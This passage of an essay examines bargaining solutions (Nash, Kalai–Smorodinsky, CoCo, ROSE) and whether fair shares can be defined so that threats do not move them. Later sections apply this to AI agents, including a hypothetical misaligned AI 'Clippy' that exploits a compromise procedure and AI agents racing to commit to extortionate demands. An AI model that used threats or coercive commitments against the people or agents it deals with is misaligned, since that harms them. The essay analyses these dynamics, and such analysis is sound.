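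The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this by replacing independence with a monotonicity axiom. Its critics reject that axiom because they object to giving weight to outcomes that nobody expects. In the first example, A could get 10 only if B settled for nothing. If A could get no more than 6, the solution would be (5, 5), so outcomes that B would never accept add 1.25 units to A's payoff. A demander therefore has a reason to invent such outcomes, or at least to keep them available.

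The equal-gain solution satisfies both independence and monotonicity, but it requires a common unit of utility, and its critics deny that there is one. Doubling all of B's utility numbers doesn't change B's preferences, but the equal-gain solution then gives A about 6.67 and B about 3.33 in B's old units. The economist John Harsanyi showed that any such two-party problem can be rescaled to make the equal-gain and Nash solutions coincide, a result used in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012). The two solutions match in the first example only because it happens to use that scale.

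Willingness to pay could serve as a common unit. It suits business deals well, but a rich person may be willing to pay more for something than a poor person to whom it matters more. Rachmilevitch also points out that one can defend scale invariance as a principle of justice, under which a person's share of a pie should not depend on how intensely the other person wants it.

Scale invariance can also have harsh results. Suppose two people divide $10. One person's utility rises in proportion to the money. The other's rises with its square root, so the first few dollars matter most to her, as they often do to people in need. Nash's solution gives her only $3.33 because, compared with an equal split, this lowers her utility by about 18% and raises the other person's by a third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her about $3.82.

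The economist Mariotti gives Nash's solution a basis in distributive justice without using independence. The Suppes–Sen principle rules out an outcome if another, with or without swapping its payoffs, would be better for both parties. Multiplying B's utilities by 1.3 in the first example changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome to (6.25, 4.875) and Nash's to (5, 6.5). Swapping the payoffs in Nash's outcome gives (6.5, 5), which is better for both parties than the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. No outcome can beat Nash's in this way, whatever the scale, because Nash's has the largest product of payoffs. But swapping payoffs makes sense only if the parties' units are comparable, and scale invariance assumes that nobody knows the right conversion rate.

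The equal-loss solution gives yet another answer. It makes each party fall short of its best possible payoff by the same amount. In the example this gives (7, 3), so each party is 3 units below its best. Like equal gain, it needs a common unit. Rachmilevitch shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant solution that always gives each of two parties at least the smaller of its equal-gain and equal-loss payoffs.

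### What a threat does to the fair share

Now suppose that A finds a way to make B lose 4 units if they fail to agree, without losing anything itself. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −4), but the outcomes they could reach by agreeing stay the same. All three formulas now give (7, 3). This equalises the gains, since each side gets 7 units more than it would with no deal. The product of their gains, 49, is also the largest possible. A could gain at most 10 units, and so could B, by going from −4 to 6, so each gets 70% of its largest possible gain.

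The table also shows what happens if B threatens A instead.

| Disagreement point | Equal gain | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no threat | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (6.25, 3.75) |
| (0, −4), A threatens B | (7, 3) | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
| (−4, 0), B threatens A | (2, 6) | (4, 6) | (5.8, 4.2) |

In every case the party that makes the threat gets more. The equal-gain solution in the last row is also wasteful, since A could have 4 instead of 2 without B getting less. It gives A only 2 because the gains have to stay equal and B has already reached its maximum.

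When the parties can divide a fixed total freely, a threat that would, if carried out, reduce A's payoff by c and B's by h raises A's share by (h − c)/2 under the equal-gain and Nash solutions. Any threat that would hurt B more than A therefore increases A's "fair" share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution seems more resistant in the example, where A gains only 0.75 from its threat, because A can never get more than 10. If B could also pay A from its own funds, A could get up to 14 before B would prefer no deal, and the solution would give A about 8.2.

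Changing the formula therefore doesn't solve the shopkeeper's problem with the arsonist. If A demands 7 and B uses (0, 0) as the disagreement point and an equal split as the fair share, B accepts slightly less than 71% of the time. If B uses (0, −4) instead, it always accepts.

Nash did not intend his 1950 theory for such cases. It assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, which excludes arson and most other threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) added the threat point to cover threats, and later theorists have looked for values that threats cannot change.

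### The argument from symmetry

Some people hope that rational agents would find the same division without agreeing on axioms. The argument is simplest in the ultimatum game. Two agents want to avoid a damaging fight, and each knows that the other reasons similarly. If one proposes a principle that gives it 60% of the money, the other can propose the mirror image, which gives the first agent 40%. An equal split is the only division that is its own mirror image, so it is the natural one to agree on.

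This is a good reason to prefer a threshold of $5 to one of $9, and reasoning about policies alone could not provide it. But it requires both parties to ignore their differences, such as that one moves first in the ultimatum game and one may be a better haggler. Nash's paper presents symmetry as an assumption that the parties have equal bargaining skill, and a party that thinks it has more skill need not accept that assumption.

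Symmetry also settles much less when the problem itself is lopsided. In the example where A can get 10 and B only 6, Nash's solution gives (5, 5) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives (6.25, 3.75). Swapping the parties' positions swaps their shares under either solution, so both treat the parties alike, and an agent that cares about doing so still has to choose between them. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* describes this as a choice between independence and monotonicity. Among solutions that satisfy the standard requirements, only Nash's is independent and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is monotonic.

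A symmetric problem may stop being symmetric when someone describes it differently. Two people dividing $10 are in the same position if we measure their shares in dollars, but not if we measure them in utility and the first few dollars matter much more to one person. The number of parties can also matter. Suppose a factory produces nothing without both its owner and its worker, so symmetry gives each of them half the profit. The owner then puts the building in one company and the machines in another. There are now three indispensable parties, and if they count as separate bargainers, symmetry gives the worker only a third.

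Perhaps a responder does not need to choose a single formula. Rachmilevitch suggests taking all the formulas that the parties consider legitimate and requiring only that each party gets at least the lowest payoff those formulas would give it. Anyone who complains about such a deal can be told that a legitimate formula would have given them no more. If B considers both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions legitimate in the example, it accepts any demand up to 6.25. This avoids losing deals when the two sides sincerely favor different legitimate formulas, but a demander who knows B's policy will always ask for 6.25. If B considers only Nash's solution legitimate, it gets 5 from demanders who adapt to its policy, but averages only about 3 from those who sincerely insist on 6.25.

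### Fair prices and exploitation

Philosophers who study exploitation, usually defined as taking unfair advantage of someone, have looked elsewhere for a fair share, and most no longer rely on an equal split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiker dying of thirst in the desert who meets someone selling a bottle of water for $1,000. If the hiker values survival at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus. An equal split would set the price at about $500,000, so by that standard the seller is being very generous.

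Alan Wertheimer, whose moral test for threats appeared earlier, proposed in 1996 that the fair price is what the good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side is under undue pressure or knows more than the other. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* explains the idea with Wertheimer's case of Joe, a motorist stuck in a snowstorm, who would pay up to 100 denarii for a tow. Jane, a passing rescuer, would accept 50. If Jane is the only rescuer, she can charge 100. If a second rescuer arrives who would also accept 50, competition brings the price down to 50. Wertheimer takes 50 as the fair price even when there is no second rescuer.

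The baseline here is a market that may not exist, instead of the absence of a deal. This explains why $1,000 is too much for a bottle of water, but it works badly with proportional rejection. If 50 denarii is the lowest price at which Jane would stop, the fair deal gives her no gain. F then equals D, the ceiling is zero, and Joe must refuse even a price of 51 and stay in the snow. With an equal split, the fair price would be 75, and he could accept a demand for 100 almost half the time. The competitive price works better when rescuers have different costs. If the second rescuer would charge 60, Jane can get about 60 in a competitive market, and Joe can accept her demand for 100 just under a fifth of the time.

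Richard raises a different objection. Wertheimer's account, as Richard reads it, treats an exploitative price as a sign of inefficiency, because more competition would have given the victim better terms. But if Jane is the only rescuer, no further competition is possible, so the price of 100 is efficient, but it still looks exploitative.

The conditions on the hypothetical market are also hard to state without a theory of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who forgets her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and that this isn't unfair. It seems less fair if somebody stole her lunch, although the pressure on her is the same. Knowing more than the other party is not always unfair either, since universities charge students for information.

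Other theories therefore start from past injustice. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that an exchange is exploitative if one party gains more, and the other less, than they would have without some earlier injustice. The economist John Roemer applies a similar test to groups, counting a group as exploited if, among other conditions, leaving society with a specified share of the assets would make it better off and everyone else worse off. The share depends on the kind of exploitation. Feudal serfs would leave with what they already own, while workers under capitalism would leave with an equal share of society's transferable property.

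Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder use people's needs as the baseline instead, so a fair deal leaves each party with enough to meet its basic needs. This is fairly easy to apply to a full-time wage but not to small purchases. Someone who buys one apple can't be expected to cover the seller's needs for a day, and the fair price would depend on how many apples the seller sells.

To see how much the baseline matters, suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to an employer, a worker would do it for as little as $2, and the employer offers $3. The employer would gain $7 from this deal and nothing without it. The table shows how often the worker could accept under each theory. The $4 living wage and the $5 wage without past injustice are made up.

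| Baseline | Fair wage | Employer's fair gain | Worker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, with the gain split equally | $6 | $4 | just under 57% |
| Competitive market with too few workers | $10 | $0 | never |
| Competitive market with too few jobs | $2 | $8 | always |
| No past injustice, when injustice has lowered the wage | $5 | $5 | just under 71% |
| No past injustice, when there was none | $3 | $7 | always |
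| Basic needs | $4 | $6 | just under 86% |

The worker's answer ranges from never to always, even though everyone agrees on the payoffs. The two competitive markets differ only in whether employers or workers are scarce, so a worker who uses Wertheimer's baseline must decide which kind of market to imagine. A worker who uses Steiner's baseline needs to know why other jobs pay so little.

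## Can a fair share be defined so that threats do not move it?

The classical bargaining formulas reward threats because they all start from what happens without a deal. A simple game helps show whether a formula could avoid this. Bob can act, and Alice can only pay him. The table shows what each of Bob's choices is worth to them.

| Bob's choice | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $60 | $30 | $90 |
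| Leisure | $20 | $41 | $61 |
| Vandalism | −$100 | $35 | −$65 |

Bob would choose leisure if left alone. If he worked instead, he would lose $11 and Alice would gain $40, so she can afford to pay him to work. The question is how much she should pay.

### A value that counts threats

One answer is the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game with side payments into two simpler games. In the first, both players get the average of their payoffs, so they agree on choosing the largest total. In the second, each player gets half the difference between its payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a contest has a standard solution, which is the most that each player can guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. A player's CoCo value is the sum of its results in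 the two games. If a and b are the payoffs of A and B, then A gets

½ × (the largest possible a + b) + ½ × (the largest a − b that A can guarantee)

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where they earn $300 and $100. They earn the most in total, $680, when the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, so each starts with half of that, $340. The shares are then adjusted using a contest in which each vendor tries to maximize its earnings relative to the other's. Both choose the beach in this contest, and the first vendor comes out $200 ahead. Half of that lead is added to the first vendor's share and subtracted from the second's,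 which gives them $440 and $240. The second vendor earns only $80 at the airport, so the first pays it $160 to go there.

This seems reasonable, because each vendor would have gone to the beach anyway. Bob's case is different, because his best choice in the contest is vandalism, which puts him $135 ahead of Alice. The largest total is $90, so they start with $45 each, and the contest brings his CoCo value to $112.50 and hers to −$22.50. Bob works, and Alice pays him $82.50. If vandalism were impossible, Bob would get $55.50 and Alice $34.50, so the possibility of vandalism costs her $57 even though it never happens. She would have been better off if they had never negotiated and Bob had stayed at home.

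Choosing another established formula doesn't help, because the main solutions that let players choose their threats all give the same result once players can pay each other. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) defend this result, the value, as a measure of what a player's position is worth. In one of their games, the first player can either let the second choose between payoffs of (1, 5) and (2, 4) or reduce both players' payoffs to zero. Standard equilibrium analysis predicts (1, 5), because the first player would lose by carrying out the threat. The value is (3, 3), which takes the threat into account because Kohlberg and Neyman think negotiating players cannot ignore it. If the first player could also lose 1 by carrying it out, the value becomes (2.5, 3.5).

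The CoCo value has been used to estimate what an official's power to grant building permits is worth. It may well predict the size of the bribe, but few people would call a bribe the official's fair share. It also encourages people to prepare new harms, because someone who finds a free way to do $1,000 of damage can demand $500 for not using it (Diffractor, 2022, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*).

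### The axiom that has to go

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) proves that the CoCo value is the only value that satisfies a short list of axioms, so a formula that ignores threats must break at least one of them. Diffractor drops the axiom that a player never loses by gaining a new move. The proof shows why, and Bob's case makes it easy to follow.

Suppose Alice gains a button that produces the CoCo payoffs, −$22.50 for her and $112.50 for Bob, whatever he does. Gaining a move cannot lower her share, and the largest total is still $90, so Bob's share cannot rise. Suppose Bob then loses all his moves except vandalism, which cannot raise his share either. In the game that remains, Bob finishes exactly $135 ahead of Alice whether or not she presses the button. Two other axioms then require his share to be at least $135 more than hers. Under one, a player who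 is ahead in every outcome must not get the smaller share, and under the other, adding a fixed sum to a player's payoffs adds the same sum to that player's share. Since the total is $90, Bob must get at least $112.50. Neither change to the game could have raised his share, so he must get at least that much in the original game too. A mirror-image argument shows that Alice must get at least −$22.50.

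The weak point is the game in which Bob can only vandalise. It might make sense for Alice to pay a lot to stop damage that Bob could not help causing, but that doesn't justify paying as much when he could choose to do something else.

Chicken gives a more familiar reason to doubt the axiom. If one car has never had a steering wheel, the other driver should swerve, and with the earlier payoffs the driver without a wheel gets 5. If that car is fitted with a wheel, the other driver can ask for a coin toss, which is worth only 2 to each, so the extra option makes its owner worse off. Under the CoCo value, both drivers get 2 with or without the wheel, because the other driver can always threaten a crash that would hurt both equally.

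### Starting from what Bob would do anyway

Perhaps the parties could start from what each would do for its own benefit if talks failed, and split what they gain by agreeing. Diffractor first suggested using a correlated equilibrium as this fallback. A correlated equilibrium is a plan, possibly involving a shared coin toss, that neither party wants to depart from if the other follows it. If one party breaks off talks, the other therefore prefers to carry out its part of the plan.

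Many games have more than one such plan. In Chicken, the plans include either driver going straight while the other swerves, and tossing a coin to decide. Each of these gives the largest total, so the choice of fallback determines the whole division. One reader argued that a harsh fallback is not necessarily a bluff, because an agent is free to adopt a policy of going straight if talks fail. Another approach is to use whatever really happens when negotiations fail as the fallback, but parties who always reach agreement never find out what that is.

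When only Bob can act, the fallback is his selfish choice, which is leisure. Working instead gains $29, and splitting that gain equally gives him $55.50 and Alice $34.50. Vandalism no longer affects the split, because he prefers leisure. But if Bob came to enjoy vandalism more, so that it was worth $41.01 to him instead of $35, he would prefer it to leisure by one cent and it would become the fallback. An equal split would then give him about $115.50 and leave Alice about $25.50 out of pocket, so a $6.01 change in his tastes would move $60 from her to him.

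This breaks continuity, the requirement that a small change in payoffs causes only a small change in shares. Continuity matters in practice because nobody can measure another person's preferences exactly. Without it, Bob would gain a great deal by exaggerating his preferences or changing them slightly.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal, also from 2022, was the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. When Bob can act and Alice can only pay, she pays him just enough to match his best selfish payoff. He works and receives $11, plus perhaps a cent to break the tie. Bob ends up with $41 and Alice with $49. If vandalism becomes worth $41.01 to him, his share rises by one cent.

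For games of this kind, Diffractor proved that no other division satisfies five axioms:

- Each party gets at least as much as it can guarantee itself.
- The parties reach the largest possible total.
- A new move changes nothing if its owner could already produce the same effect with other moves.
- Bob never loses by gaining a move.
- Giving Bob buttons that destroy payoffs, at no cost to him, changes nothing.

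The last of these is called threat resistance. The proof starts with a smaller game in which Bob can only work or press a button that gives Alice $49 and himself $41. He can guarantee himself $41 with the button, and Alice gets at least $49 whatever he does. The largest total is $90, so the first two axioms allow only the division ($49, $41), with Alice's share first.

Suppose Bob also gets buttons that destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By threat resistance, the shares stay the same. Adding leisure and vandalism doesn't change the shares either, because these moves are redundant. Bob could already produce the same results by pressing the special button and then destroying $29 of Alice's payoff, or $149 of hers and $6 of his own.

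Finally, removing the special button and the destructive ones leaves the original game. Bob has lost moves, so he cannot get more than $41. He can still guarantee himself $41 by choosing leisure, so he gets exactly that, and Alice gets the rest of the $90.

When both parties can act, ROSE imagines tossing a coin to decide who moves first. The first mover, say A, commits to a move. B could respond with whatever is best for itself, but A pays B just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. A therefore keeps the total minus B's best selfish payoff. Let P be the most that A can keep in this way:

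P = the maximum, over A's moves, of [max (a + b) − max b]

B chooses the response in both of the inner maxima, and either party may randomise. Let Q be the corresponding figure when B moves first, and let T be the largest total in the whole game. The second mover offers the first mover P or Q to take part in the plan that produces T, and keeps the remainder. Averaging over the coin toss gives

A's share = ½(T + P − Q)

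B's share = ½(T + Q − P)

The formula gives each party half the largest total, adjusted by half the difference between what the two could extract by moving first. For Alice and Bob, T is 90, P is 49 and Q is 41, which gives the same shares as before. The CoCo value has the same structure, but it adjusts by the result of a contest in which the players try to hurt each other. Under ROSE, a new way to burn $100 of B's money does not help A, because using it lowers both inner maxima by $100 and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

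The formula is closely related to blocking the other side from getting more than its fair share. If A considers the division that results when it moves first to be fair, it will let B have only T − P. B makes the same self-serving judgement and lets A have only T − Q. Under Stuart Armstrong's rule, each side would get what the other thinks it deserves and the rest would be wasted, whereas under ROSE they split the rest equally. Splitting leftovers normally rewards people who exaggerate their claims, but here the moves and payoffs determine both claims, so a party can gain only by changing the moves or payoffs.

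If Alice uses ROSE with proportional rejection, Bob's fair payoff, F, is $41. Suppose he demands his CoCo value of $112.50. If he would choose leisure after a refusal, his payoff from refusal, D, is also $41, so the ceiling on her acceptance probability is zero and she should always refuse. If he would really carry out the vandalism, D is $35, and she can accept slightly less than 8% of the time. If Alice used the CoCo value as his fair payoff instead, she would always accept his demand.

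### No deal as a limit on demands

Without money, the parties need another way to compare their gains. Each point on the Pareto frontier gives an exchange rate, which is how many units of utility one party must give up there for the other to gain one more. As in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party's best outcome is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. At a ROSE point, both parties fall short of their best outcomes by the same amount, measured at that point's exchange rate.

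In the earlier example, A can get at most 10 and B at most 6, and beyond (4, 6), each extra unit for A means one less for B. The ROSE point is (7, 3), where each gets 3 units less than their maximum. The next table compares it with Nash's solution.

| Payoffs without a deal | Nash | ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no threat | (5, 5) | (7, 3) |
| (0, −4), A threatens B | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
| (−4, 0), B threatens A | (4, 6) | (7, 3) |
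| (0, 3), B has an honest offer elsewhere | (4, 6) | (5.5, 4.5) |

The threats make no difference because neither changes the most anyone can get. A could not get more than 10 however desperate B became. The outside offer matters because B would now walk away if A asked for more than 7. Under ROSE, the no-deal outcome matters only when it limits what the other side can demand. Ray and Vohra (2024) treat groups similarly. In their model, what some parties could get by leaving together limits the possible settlements, but nobody subtracts it from the payoffs before dividing the gains.

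This gives only partial protection. If A can sabotage B's offer elsewhere, the no-deal outcome returns to (0, 0) and B's share falls from 4.5 to 3, so A gains by threatening sabotage. The protection also disappears if A and B can pay each other without limit from their own funds. A's threat to make B lose 4 then raises the most A can hope for from 10 to 14, and the ROSE point moves from (5, 5) to (7, 3), as Nash's does.

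A solution can be unfair even if threats have no effect on it. ROSE gives A 7 units without any threat, while Nash's solution gives A that much only if A threatens B. A gets this much under ROSE because of outcomes that B would never accept. If A could get no more than 6, the ROSE point would be (5, 5), so these outcomes add 2 units to A's payoff. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they add 1.25.

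One defence of (7, 3) is that neither party should do worse than in a fair lottery over who decides. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) studies parties with no fixed disagreement point, who know that if they fail to agree, a coin toss will decide which of them chooses the outcome. In the example, A would choose (10, 0) and B could choose (4, 6), which averages (7, 3). No ROSE point is worse for either party than this coin toss, whereas Nash's (5, 5) is worse for A. The lottery also gives people no reason to lie about which outcome they like best. But it equalises only their chances of deciding, and A still benefits from having more to take.

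The money version also has a moral problem, because it lets Bob keep whatever he could gain by doing as he likes. Nozick's slave-owner would have carried out the beating anyway, and if he enjoys beating the slave, he can charge for stopping. A landlord who would rather keep a tenant's deposit can keep it. ROSE uses the statistical baseline in both cases, even though the victim has a right to something better. It also rewards people for acquiring harmful tastes. If Bob learns to enjoy vandalism enough that it is worth $60 to him, his share rises from $41 to $60 and Alice's falls to $30.

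### Threats that depend on the response

The buttons in the threat-resistance axiom destroy payoffs whatever the victim does. Real extortionists usually make the harm conditional, so that the victim can avoid it by giving in. Diffractor acknowledges that such threats still benefit the extortionist under ROSE.

The man with the match can burn stock worth $100 at a cost to himself of $5. If the shopkeeper can only pay him to choose one act or another, his selfish choice is to go home, so ROSE gives him nothing, while the CoCo value gives him $47.50. Now suppose one of her moves is to hand over $10, and one of his is to burn the stock unless she does. If he moves first, her best response is to pay, and he gets $10. If she moves first and refuses, his best response is to go home, and he gets nothing. His ROSE value is the average of the two, $5.

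If he raises his demand to just under $100, paying still costs her slightly less than the fire would, so his ROSE value rises to almost $50. This is more than his CoCo value, which accounts for the $5 that the fire would cost him.

Diffractor still considers ROSE a large improvement. The demander's gain from a conditional threat is proportional to what he would receive, not to the damage he threatens, so a $10 demand is worth $5 to the man making it whether the stock is worth $100 or $1,000. The victim also has an equal chance of moving first. But greater damage allows a larger demand, so some incentive to invent worse harms remains.

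A reader's objection points in the opposite direction. A baker has made a loaf that Alice values at $5, and he can give it to her or throw it away. Under ROSE, she has to pay him only one cent, because he gains nothing by throwing it away. The reader noticed that the baker could phone Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, his selfish choice is then not to bake, so Alice has to promise him $1.01. If she has only an even chance of wanting the bread, she could instead promise to pay $2.02 when she does want it. On average, the baker covers his costs but never makes a profit of more than a cent.

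However, when a seller values a widget at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, ROSE gives a price of $9, which splits the gain equally. The price depends on the moves available to them. The $9 price assumes that nothing happens unless both agree on a price, so a seller who moves first can insist on $13 and a buyer who moves first can insist on $5. If the seller could only hand over the widget or keep it, the price would be about $5. Similarly, the baker would get $2.50 for his loaf if he could insist on a price.

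The baker profits only if he can refuse to hand over bread until Alice pays. This has the same form as an extortionist's refusal to spare the shopkeeper's stock until the shopkeeper pays, so a new formula that gave no weight to conditional threats might take away the baker's profit too.

An official who can sign a building permit or withhold it, and loses nothing either way, is in the same position as the baker. The CoCo value gives each of them half of what the other party gains. ROSE gives each of them a cent if they can only act, and half if they can insist on a price. Most people think the baker should make a profit and the official should get nothing. A formula that uses only moves and payoffs can't produce both answers, because it leaves out the relevant difference, which is that the baker owns the bread and the official has no right to sell the permit.

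### Several fair shares, and the search for a better one

The frontier may also have more than one ROSE point. Suppose it runs in straight lines from (0, 10) to (8, 8) and then to (10, 0), and both parties get nothing if they fail to agree. Then (8, 8), (5, 8.75) and (8.75, 5) are all ROSE points. Each party could sincerely defend the one that gives it the most. If both insisted, and each allowed the other only the amount the other gets at that point, they would get 5 each.

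Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which point to choose, with the worst ROSE payoffs as the new disagreement point. In this example, starting again from (5, 5) raises each party's minimum payoff from 5 to about 6.9, and another round raises it to about 7.6. The parties approach (8, 8), and they lose little by stopping after a few rounds. John Harsanyi had proposed a similar second round for the many-player version of the CoCo value. Nobody has proved that the procedure always works for ROSE. One reader also worried that a stubborn party could make its threats about the choice of point instead. Diffractor replied that nothing can stop someone from doing this, but that others can make sure that person doesn't gain by it.

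Games with more than two players caused another difficulty. Diffractor first tried dividing the players into two teams and giving each player its average contribution to a team. This failed in an example where the residents of a shared house live with a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar in it. The bomb counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The formula gave it a share only slightly above −1, less than the 0 it could get by exploding. Placing all the players in a random order, instead of forming two teams, guarantees every player at least what it could secure alone.

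When players cannot pay each other, it is also unclear whether a ROSE solution always exists. Diffractor proved a general existence theorem for formulas of this type, but it requires that a player keep a positive share even when the exchange rate gives that player's own payoffs no weight. ROSE fails this condition because the others give the player only the minimum needed to secure the player's help, and in this case that minimum shrinks to zero. The theorem might be repairable, but Diffractor had not repaired it. The uniqueness proof for Bob's case extends to games in which both parties act, but only with extra axioms that Diffractor did not find entirely satisfying.

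In a later comment, Diffractor reported finding a different formula that provably resists conditional threats, but said a lot of work remained. No post about it was listed on Diffractor's forum page in late 2024. *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) sketches two variants of ROSE, neither aimed at conditional threats. One lets players take several turns in varying orders, and the other allows for some loss when players transfer utility.

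Work on AI agents still uses values that count threats. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) extends the CoCo value to games in which many players make a series of decisions. The May 2026 version measures the strength of each group by how far ahead it could finish if everyone else united against it. It uses these figures to calculate payments that make cooperation worthwhile, and shows that sampling some of the possible groups gives good estimates in a game with 12 players. Agents paid in this way would have a reason to learn new ways of hurting each other, even if they never used them.

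DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), models AI agents that tell each other both what they demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. Before that, they can commit to limits on how they will choose either. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will settle on the same bargaining solution. An agent that uses ROSE could therefore meet one that uses the CoCo value, and in Bob's case they would disagree by $71.50 about his fair share.

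## What if the demander has committed itself and does not adapt?

Proportional rejection deters demanders who learn how a responder will answer before they decide what to ask for. But some demanders commit to a demand without looking at the responder's policy. One that has committed to asking for $9 of $10 will do so whatever the policy is, so when the responder rejects, both lose money and the policy has deterred no one.

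DiGiovanni (2023) raises this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He uses the name Fair Policy for committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He grants, for the sake of argument, that agents who want a fair deal would all pick the same one, which sets aside disputes over bargaining formulas. But he argues that anyone who uses the policy has to refuse to adapt. A responder that adjusted to each demander's commitments would soon meet demanders committed to taking nearly everything, so it fixes its policy and leaves the adjusting to them. A demander can reason the same way. If many responders give in to demands that cannot change, a demander gains by making such a demand and by not learning anything that might weaken it.

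The result is a commitment race, in which each side wants to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and each can either commit blindly to demanding $9 or wait. If both wait, they get $5 each. If only one commits, it gets $9 and the other gets $1. If both commit, they get nothing. When the chance that the other commits is k, committing is worth 9(1 − k) dollars on average and waiting is worth 5(1 − k) + k, so committing is better whenever k is below 80%. If a clash also cost each agent $100, to represent something as destructive as a war, committing would be better only when k is below about 4%. But if each agent were 97% sure that the other would wait, both would still commit, and they would clash.

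DiGiovanni doesn't expect most agents to make hawkish demands, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. But he claims nobody can be confident that every powerful AI system will find the risk of making hawkish demands too great.

### Two assumptions that would rescue the policy

The Fair Policy would prevent these clashes if nearly every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopted it. For that to happen, agents that have to commit before they can communicate would each need to arrive at the policy independently. Some decision theorists expect this because they think capable agents will reason alike, and that each can treat its own choice as settling what the others choose.

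DiGiovanni doubts that agents will reason so much alike. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. There is also no obvious best method for them all to discover, because how well a way of bargaining works depends on the other party. Agents with different histories may therefore learn different methods. They may also face their most important negotiations before they have become very good at reasoning or bargaining.

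The policy would also succeed if the demander chose its own policy as a best response to it. DiGiovanni argues that the responder has no right to count on this, since it has declined to do the same. A reader suggested that the demander might read the responder's source code, see that it will refuse a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni replied that a demander committed to a high demand could likewise expect the responder to read its code and give way.

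Updateless decision theory explained how a responder could stand by its rejections, but it doesn't determine which agent adapts. If two updateless agents both ignore information that would harm their bargaining position, they will ignore each other's demands and be back in a game of Chicken, where neither sees the other's move. DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness may prevent careless commitments, such as insisting on one bargaining formula because the agent had never thought of another. Two careful agents could still race to commit first.

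*Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains more exactly why an agent might choose not to look. In its example, Alice has registered her bargaining program on a trusted server, and Bob can read it before choosing his own, which would let him avoid an incompatible demand. But Alice may have included a clause that raises her demand if Bob has visited the server, because a visitor probably came in order to adapt. Bob could instead write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible, but Alice can write a clause against that too. So he may prefer to commit without reading her program and accept some risk of conflict.

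DiGiovanni wants researchers to stop asking what happens in Nash equilibrium, because agents with a reason to stay ignorant of each other's strategies may never reach one. Past behaviour may be a poor guide to what an agent will do now, since earlier dealings usually had lower stakes and both agents may have changed their views. He recommends asking what each agent believes about the other and what it expects each commitment to achieve. Proportional rejection looks weaker by that standard, because it forms an equilibrium with a fair demand only if the demander has the right belief about the responder.

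### Opting out of a compromise

Yudkowsky's older proposal has a similar problem. Each side works down a list of steadily worse settlements until the lists meet, which limits the damage when two agents make incompatible demands, but only if both take part. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and another called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy opts out because it is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, doesn't consider conflict very bad, and expects Friendly to bargain harder once the procedure has made conflict less dangerous.

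In an invented example, Clippy demands $8 of $10 and expects Friendly to give in 90% of the time, which makes the demand worth $7.20. With the procedure, a clash would leave Clippy with about $5 instead of nothing. If the procedure led Friendly to stand firm half the time, Clippy would average only $6.50. If Friendly still stood firm only 10% of the time, Clippy would average $7.70 and would want to join.

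Friendly could therefore promise to demand no more from a Clippy that joins than from one that stays out. The promise is hard to verify, because it concerns what Friendly would have done if it had believed something else.

### What a committed demander loses

Samin (2024) argues in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that a demander's commitment should make no difference to the responder. Under proportional rejection, an agent that has bound itself to offering $4 has the same 83% chance of acceptance as any other agent offering $4, and averages slightly less than the $5 it could have had. A commenter proposed a rock with "$9" painted on it as the extreme case of a demander that can't adapt, and was told that the rock also averages just under $5, so nobody gains by becoming one.

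This is correct for a demander that meets only responders who follow the rule. But a demander that committed itself earlier did so on a guess about whom it would meet, and some of the responders it had in mind may give in to any demand.

Let y be the share of such yielders, and p the probability that each of the other responders accepts. A demander that can't tell them apart gets its way with probability

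y + (1 − y)p

The unfair demand loses out to a fair one only if this is below the usual ceiling, c = (F − D)/(U − D). Rearranging gives

p < (c − y)/(1 − y)

For a $9 demand, c is 5/9 (about 56%). If a tenth of responders yield, the others must accept less than (5/9 − 1/10)/(9/10) of the time, or about 51%, so that the demander doesn't gain by committing. If they accept just under 56% of the time instead, the demander's overall chance of acceptance is about 60%, and it gains by committing to $9 because it averages about $5.40.

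The extra rejection needed, c minus the new limit, is y(1 − c)/(1 − y). It grows faster than the number of yielders, as the table shows.

| Responders who always yield | Others must accept a $9 demand less than | Others must accept a $6 demand less than | Average for the others when offered $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
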